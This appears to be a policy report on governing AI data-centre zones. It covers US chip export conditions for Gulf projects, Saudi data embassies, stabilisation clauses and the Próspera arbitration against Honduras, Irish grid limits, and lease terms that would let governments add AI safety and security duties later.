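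A bill supported by congressman Bill Foster would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for chips sent abroad. The department could choose on-site inspections, statements from the companies or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia also announced in late November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which can support American government audits.

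The bill could still produce weak checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version a House committee passed in March required only "periodic" inspections, if Commerce chose inspections at all. A company that knows the date can hide whatever it doesn't want inspectors to find. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

Even perfect location checks would show only that G42's chips were in the right building. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would deal with Chinese companies that remotely use chips in foreign data centres. It would also give Congress 30 days to block some licences for advanced chips. That power may be of little use in the UAE, where the largest buyers no longer need licences.

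### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but receives less favourable treatment. Its state-backed AI company Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In November 2025 BIS approved the same number of chips for Humain as for G42, under similar conditions.

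At the density Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi, 35,000 of these chips need about 70 MW, or little more than 1% of Humain's planned capacity. The United States can therefore still use nearly all the chips Humain wants as leverage. It could make each further batch depend on how well Humain had protected the previous one, and it could add a duty concerning models. However, Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf countries. If Saudi Arabia gets the same terms, BIS will lose the chance to review each batch.

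### A data centre under foreign law

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its telecoms regulator published in April 2025, provides for three kinds of "data embassy", where another country's law would apply:

| Type | Who would use it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own data and services | That government's, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia |
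| Extended hub | Customers of a company that a foreign government has accepted as operator | That government's, under a similar agreement |
| Virtual hub | Customers of a cloud provider in Saudi Arabia | For customers' data, the law of an approved foreign state |

The main aim is to reassure foreign customers that Saudi courts and officials won't read their data. Estonia made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backups of important state records there. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian part of the data centre without Estonia's permission. That works well for tax and land records, but a cluster that could train a frontier model would raise harder questions about inspection.

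Suppose Japan agreed to an extended hub near Riyadh, the operator filled it with Nvidia chips, and an American company trained models there. Saudi inspectors could check the substation but might have no right to examine the servers. Japan would have the legal authority, but its inspectors would be 8,000 km away and would need Saudi Arabia to admit them. American officials could ask the AI company for its records. They could inspect the chips only if the operator had agreed and neither Japan nor Saudi Arabia objected.

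BIS could refuse to license chips for a data embassy until both the host and the foreign government consent in writing to inspections. The validated end user scheme already lets BIS ask the host for assurances. Once the chips arrive, either government could refuse inspectors entry, and the United States would have to rely on threats to restrict future shipments.

Data embassies could make AI rules stricter or looser, depending on whose law applies. If a country with strong rules on training accepted a hub, those rules might cover work in Saudi Arabia that would otherwise fall outside them. But a customer of a virtual hub could look for an approved country with hardly any rules. The EU's AI Act would be less affected, because it applies to any model sold in Europe.

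### Diversion, theft and the safety of models

Nearly all the known duties protect the chips or secure the site. They are intended to prevent theft and the diversion of chips or computing time to anyone the United States hasn't approved.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Send chips only to approved recipients | July 2026 rule for the UAE, or an individual licence | Prevent diversion |
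| Check who rents the compute | 2025 agreement with the UAE | Prevent diversion by remote access |
| Meet security and reporting requirements | November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain | Prevent diversion and theft |
| Admit American officials for reviews | Validated end user scheme, for data centres that use it | Prevent diversion and theft |
| Verify the location or inventory of chips | Chip Security Act, not yet law | Prevent smuggling |
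| Keep chips out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction | General export rules | Prevent misuse by the customer |
| Test models, report training runs or report dangerous behaviour | No published condition | Make models safer |

The rule on weapons comes closest to model safety, and it still applies to companies on the UAE list. But it concerns what a customer intends to do with the chips. A company that trained a model for ordinary commercial use, without noticing that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, would not obviously break the rule.

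OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* connects the project to "safe, secure, and broadly beneficial" AI but lists no safety duty specific to the site. OpenAI's own safeguards and the laws on its models may still apply in Abu Dhabi, but those duties apply to the company and would be the same if it trained the model in Ohio.

BIS could try to add a duty about models. It regulates exports to protect national security and serve foreign policy, so it could probably justify testing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons more easily than a general safety review. But OpenAI would then face a mandatory test for a model it trained in Abu Dhabi, even though testing would be voluntary if it trained the same model in the United States. It could avoid the duty by training at home and sending the finished model abroad.

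### What the United States gets from the arrangement

Supporters of the Gulf projects can point to concessions that the United States would otherwise have struggled to get. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American technology. American companies will operate the first cluster, and American officials help decide who may use the campus.

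How much oversight the deal adds depends on what would have happened without it. If G42 would otherwise have built with Chinese chips, the deal gives the United States oversight of data centres it would have had little influence over. But if OpenAI would otherwise have put its share of the campus's chips in Texas, they would have been easier for American officials to reach and harder for Iran to attack. In that case, the deal extends American oversight to Abu Dhabi only by sending compute there that the United States could have overseen at home.

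The oversight also changes with American foreign policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. By December, congressional leaders wanted to ban sales of a more advanced generation of chips to China for at least 18 months. An operator in the Gulf has to follow whichever policy is current, and people who live near its data centres have no say in that policy.

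### What the UAE gets

Public accountability is weak in the UAE. It has no elected legislature that could stop the project, and residents can't organise against a data centre as those in the Western Downs did. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, controls G42, serves as national security adviser and chairs the council responsible for AI. His conflict of interest is greater than that of Bangladesh's zone authority because he has a personal stake in G42.

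American accountability for the deal is limited too. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule, saying that the royal behind G42 and the investment firm MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to President Trump's family. Under the rule, BIS will "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. BIS justified the rule by the UAE's military cooperation and its export controls. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the international export control groups. Congress has good reason to ask for the full terms of the deal, though none of this proves that the investments influenced the rule.

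The UAE's influence over OpenAI through computing power will be modest at first. Even when complete, the 1 GW cluster would have an eighth of the capacity OpenAI has agreed to lease at Portsmouth, Ohio, so the company could survive losing it. The UAE may gain more influence through investment. OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A major investor can influence a company's decisions wherever its data centres are, and American chip licences don't restrict who invests in OpenAI.

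## Can a government tighten the rules once a zone is running?

Governments have designed almost all their zones without AI obligations, but they could add them later. A company that has put billions of dollars into a building can't easily leave when the rules change. Tightening the rules is harder if an earlier government promised to keep the law as it was. Honduras made such a promise to investors in its self-governing zones, and one group is now seeking $1.63 billion from the country.

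### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how deals between foreign companies and host governments become obsolete. Before a mining company invests, it can go elsewhere, and nobody knows how much the mine will yield, so the government offers low taxes. Once the mine is dug and profitable, the company can't move it, and the government no longer needs to reward the company for taking a risk. The government then raises taxes or demands part ownership. Saudi Arabia, for example, acquired 25% of the American-owned oil company Aramco in 1973 and all of it by 1980.

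Power shifts to the host less reliably when technology keeps changing. *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (Kobrin, 1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no general tendency for their bargains to become obsolete the way bargains in mining and oil did. A company that kept bringing in new technology could keep its bargaining power or even gain some.

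A data centre has features of both. The buildings and the grid connection stay where they are, like a mine, but the company has to keep buying new chips. At Abilene, servers and networking would cost about $20.8 billion, and land, buildings and power equipment would cost $10.4 billion. If chips last four years, as IFP assumes, a company that runs the campus for 20 years will buy five sets of computing equipment, for $104 billion at constant prices. About 9% of its total investment would then be in things it can't move.

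### What happens when the chips wear out

Every four years, the company decides whether to invest another $20.8 billion in the same site. A government that wants the money has a reason to regulate the company lightly. But the company already has a suitable building with electricity there. To leave, it would have to spend around $10.4 billion on another building and wait for a grid connection. If a new security duty added 3% to the campus's capital cost, or about $940 million, complying would be much cheaper than moving. The company could recover some of its money by selling the old site, although a buyer would face the same duty.

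A company could also move its existing chips before they wear out, but it would need another building with enough power and the right cooling. The equipment from a 500 MW site loses about $240 million in value each month it stands idle. A company is therefore least likely to leave just after installing new chips.

This reasoning works best when one company owns everything. At Abilene, Crusoe can't move the buildings, but its tenant's customer, OpenAI, has already put its planned expansion elsewhere. AI rules mostly concern the company that trains the models, which is often the one that can leave most easily. Long leases make leaving harder, and OpenAI has agreed to lease its data centres at Portsmouth, Ohio, for 20 years, which is long enough for several generations of chips.

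The host government may also have no formal role when the company replaces its chips. A company doesn't normally need planning permission to swap servers inside an existing building. It has to go back to the government if the new chips require more electricity or larger cooling equipment outside. For other replacements, the government can require a review only if the original terms provide for one.

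### Promises to keep the law as it is

Companies know that a host government may change the terms once they have built, so they often ask for a stabilisation clause, a promise that protects a project from later changes in the law. The strictest clauses keep the project under the law as it stood on the day of signing. A softer version lets new laws apply but requires the government to compensate the company for the cost.

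A site with frozen rules might be exempt from a new law on reporting AI training runs. Under the softer version, the site would have to comply, but the government could owe about $520 million if a new security duty cost 3% of a 500 MW site's capital cost.

An investment treaty can protect a company that has no such clause. These treaties typically require governments to treat foreign investors fairly and to compensate them for taking their property. An investor can often bring a claim before international arbitrators instead of the host country's courts. Many cases go to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. The arbitrators can't strike down a law, but they can order the government to pay large sums in compensation for its effects.

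### Honduras and its self-governing zones

Honduras first tried to create highly autonomous regions in 2011, following an idea promoted by the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court ruled the scheme unconstitutional in October 2012. In December, Congress dismissed four constitutional judges who had opposed it, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account critical of the zones. A month later Congress amended the constitution to allow a similar scheme, the Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials).

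The best-known ZEDE is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Honduras approved it in December 2017. It has its own taxes, an arbitration centre and a legal code adapted from American models. Companies in regulated industries can follow Honduran law, the law of one of about 30 other countries or a rule written for them, according to *Honduras Próspera*, by Brimen, a co-founder of the company behind the zone. That company planned to earn money by developing land and charging residents for government services.

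Honduras protected investors with several overlapping promises. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the company's pleading in its arbitration case, sets them out:

- Under the ZEDE law, investors would keep their rights for at least ten years after any repeal.
- An investment treaty with Kuwait guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years. The company argues that this covers American investors too, because Honduras promised them terms as good as those it gave anyone else.
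- The company signed its own stability agreement with the government in March 2021.

The two sides amended that agreement on 18 November 2021, ten days before Xiomara Castro won the presidency on a platform that included abolishing the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law and voted to remove the zones from the constitution, as ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) records. Congress never completed the constitutional change.

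The Supreme Court went further on 20 September 2024 and ruled that the zones' entire legal basis had been unconstitutional from the start. The ruling banned new zones, but the court had yet to explain what would happen to existing ones, according to Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). The company accuses Castro's government of packing the court. Critics of the zones can reply that the zones exist only because Congress removed judges in 2012.

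Próspera maintained that the ruling didn't apply to its residents and businesses, and it has stayed open. In March 2026, Brimen counted 483 registered companies and other legal entities and 2,399 residents, only 255 of whom lived there physically. *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reports that in September the state's chief lawyer filed a criminal complaint accusing two people of treason and usurping public functions, after one of them took an oath as the zone's "civil prosecutor". More than four years after the repeal, Honduras has neither closed the zone nor accepted it as legal.

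### The claim for $1.63 billion

Honduras Próspera and two related companies began arbitration against Honduras in December 2022 under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. They originally sought about $10.7 billion, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). In October 2025 they asked for $1.63 billion, plus interest, legal costs and $1 million for harm from threats and harassment. Instead of awarding the $1.63 billion, the arbitrators could order Honduras to restore the companies' rights for the full period of the stability promise and pay for losses in the meantime.

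Even the lower figure is roughly 4% of Honduras's annual GDP. It is about ten times the $166 million the companies say they had raised, because they base it on the profits they expected. A government that signs a stability promise can therefore owe far more than the investor has spent.

Honduras has lost two procedural arguments. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's objection that the companies should have gone to Honduran courts first. In March 2026 it refused to decide the other objections before hearing the main case, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026). Neither decision settles whether Honduras broke its promises. In September 2026 the case was still at the evidence stage, and the arbitrators were due to visit the zone's sites in October.

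Honduras argues that the trade agreement's exception for a country's essential security interests defeats the treaty claims. A government defending a rule on the theft of model weights would probably use a similar exception. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the exception applies in Honduras's case, but it noted that the argument might not defeat the claims under the stability agreement. A government could therefore defeat the treaty claims and still have to pay for breaking its contract.

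Honduras also left ICSID in 2024, but the case continued. A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026 to reassure investors, according to *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) by the think tank IISD. IISD points out that poor countries with large debts face political pressure to look friendly to investors, even when investors' claims could strain their budgets.

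### How similar is a data centre zone?

Data centre zones share Próspera's basic political problem. A government makes promises to attract an investment that will last for decades, and a later government may have been elected to oppose it. But most data centre zones give companies far less independence from the state than Próspera does.

| | Próspera | British AI Growth Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and business law | The zone's own code | Ordinary national law |
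| Disputes | The zone's arbitration centre | Ordinary courts |
| Taxes | The zone's own, at low rates | Ordinary taxes, with an electricity discount in some zones |
| Promise of legal stability | 50 years, according to the company | None in the published terms |
| Can an American investor bring a treaty claim? | Yes | No, because Britain and the United States have no such treaty |

A new British law on AI would apply inside a zone without Parliament having to repeal anything. It would also harm a company much less than Honduras harmed Próspera by abolishing the legal basis of its business. A developer that had to report its training runs could still operate its data centre, so it would struggle to argue that the government had taken its property.

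The risk is higher in some other countries. Poland has an investment treaty with the United States, and a company can sometimes get treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in a third country. The data embassies in Saudi Arabia's draft law would resemble Próspera more closely, because another country's law would apply to the servers. If Saudi Arabia agreed to this in a treaty and later wanted to inspect the chips, it might have to renegotiate with the other government first.

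A government usually takes less legal risk by loosening rules than by tightening them. President Trump could drop Biden's AI duties on federal land without a legal fight because no company had signed a lease containing them, and a company is unlikely to sue over being relieved of a duty.

### Money and services that depend on the site

A government may come to depend on a data centre even if it has made no legal promise. English councils keep the growth in business rates from AI Growth Zones for 25 years. At the annual revenue that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects, one completed site would bring in £125 million to £250 million over that period. A council that has planned its social care or road repairs around that money will oppose anything that might close the site.

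That is a problem for enforcing local rules on noise and water, because the council would have to act against one of its own sources of income. It should matter less for AI duties, because the national government would impose them and the council would receive the same rates whether or not a tenant had to report its training runs.

A government could become more dependent on a zone if public services relied on its computing power. Britain's Data Centre Covenant encourages operators to supply secure computing power to the National Health Service. If a hospital's records or diagnostic tools ran on a site, ministers would be very reluctant to cut off the site's electricity. They could require essential services to have a backup at another site, though this would mean paying for computing power that is rarely used. They could also design penalties that stop one tenant's work while the rest of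 the building keeps running.

### Ireland's grid restrictions

Ireland tightened its rules after data centres had clustered around Dublin, but mainly for those not yet connected to the grid. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the network companies to consider each proposed data centre's location, whether it could generate or store enough power to match its demand, and whether it could use less when electricity was scarce. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centres in the Dublin area before 2028.

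Data centres with signed connection agreements could keep operating and grow into capacity they had reserved but not yet used. Partly for that reason, data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, despite the restrictions. The developers that Ireland turned away had much weaker grounds for a claim than Próspera, because they had no contract for the government to break.

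The regulator's current policy, from December 2025, lets new data centres connect if they bring matching generation or storage and make it available to the electricity market. After a transition period, they must also cover at least 80% of their annual consumption with new renewable electricity from Ireland. An older data centre can keep its existing connection, but if it applies for a larger one, the network company can apply newer terms.

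Public pressure continued in November 2026, when thousands of people marched in Dublin to demand a moratorium on large new data centres (Wade, 2026, *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*). At the time, the Irish government was leading the member states' negotiations on the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act. Wade, who is critical of the industry, argues that the draft act would favour large American technology companies, on which Ireland's economy depends. A country can evidently restrict data centres' use of its grid while remaining friendly to their owners in other ways.

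Exempting existing sites would be a bigger mistake for AI rules than for grid rules. A data centre's grid connection limits how much power it can draw, but its operator can still greatly increase its compute by replacing the chips. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6 times a year, a 500 MW site that replaces its chips after four years will have about 6.6 times as much compute. A government that exempted all sites built before 2027 could find that those sites host the most capable models of the 2030s.

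### Terms that can change later

A government that isn't ready to impose AI duties can still reserve the right to do so. It could include terms like these in a lease, or in the agreement that gives a site grid priority:

1. The government reviews the site's AI duties every three years. It also reviews them whenever the operator has replaced a quarter of the chips or increased the site's total compute by half.
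2. Before each new block of electricity, the operator and its large tenants show that they meet the duties then in force.
3. After a serious breach, the government may withhold the next block, then the electricity discount, and finally the right to use the site for AI.
4. Any promise about taxes or prices excludes rules on safety, security and reporting, and the companies acknowledge that these rules will change.

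The first term has to define "replacement" carefully, because operators can change chips a few racks at a time. Developers could also benefit from the reviews. After four years of improvement at the same rate, a 500 MW site could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 17 hours instead of nearly five days. The government could then raise the reporting threshold in return for better security or access for inspectors.

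A government can more believably threaten to withhold electricity for an expansion than to close a working data centre, because nobody yet depends on the part that hasn't opened. This threat could be powerful on the largest campuses, such as those in Abu Dhabi and Portsmouth, where the first phase is a tenth of the planned capacity or less. Once the last block is connected, the government can no longer make this threat and would have to rely on annual benefits and the reviews.

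The power to revoke permission needs to last as long as the site does. *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers*, by the American research group AI Now Institute, recommends permits that local governments can revoke if a developer breaks the conditions at any time in the property's life. Ordinary planning permission in England is less suitable because a council can revoke it only before the work is finished and may have to pay compensation. Shutting down a lawful use later can also be expensive. A lease or grid agreement could state from the start that the company gets no compensation if it loses a benefit through its own breach.

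The fourth term would protect the government against both kinds of claim in the Honduran case. A company couldn't easily argue that it had expected the safety rules to stay the same if it had signed a statement that they would change. It would also have no contractual promise of fixed safety rules to enforce. The government could still offer stable taxes, which matter to investors and have little to do with oversight.

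Judging by IFP's argument about unpredictable approvals, investors will want higher returns if the rules can change later. The government can limit that cost by listing the kinds of duty it may add, such as reporting, security and inspections, and giving a year's notice of each change. It could also agree to pay part of the cost of complying above a fixed amount, as long as operators still had to meet the duty in full.

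Britain could tighten its rules in 2030, when it is due to review its electricity discount for AI Growth Zones. Before the discount starts in 2027, ministers could announce that from 2030 it will go only to sites that meet a security standard for model weights and identify their large tenants. Developers would have three years to prepare and could write these requirements into their tenants' contracts before the first chips arrive.
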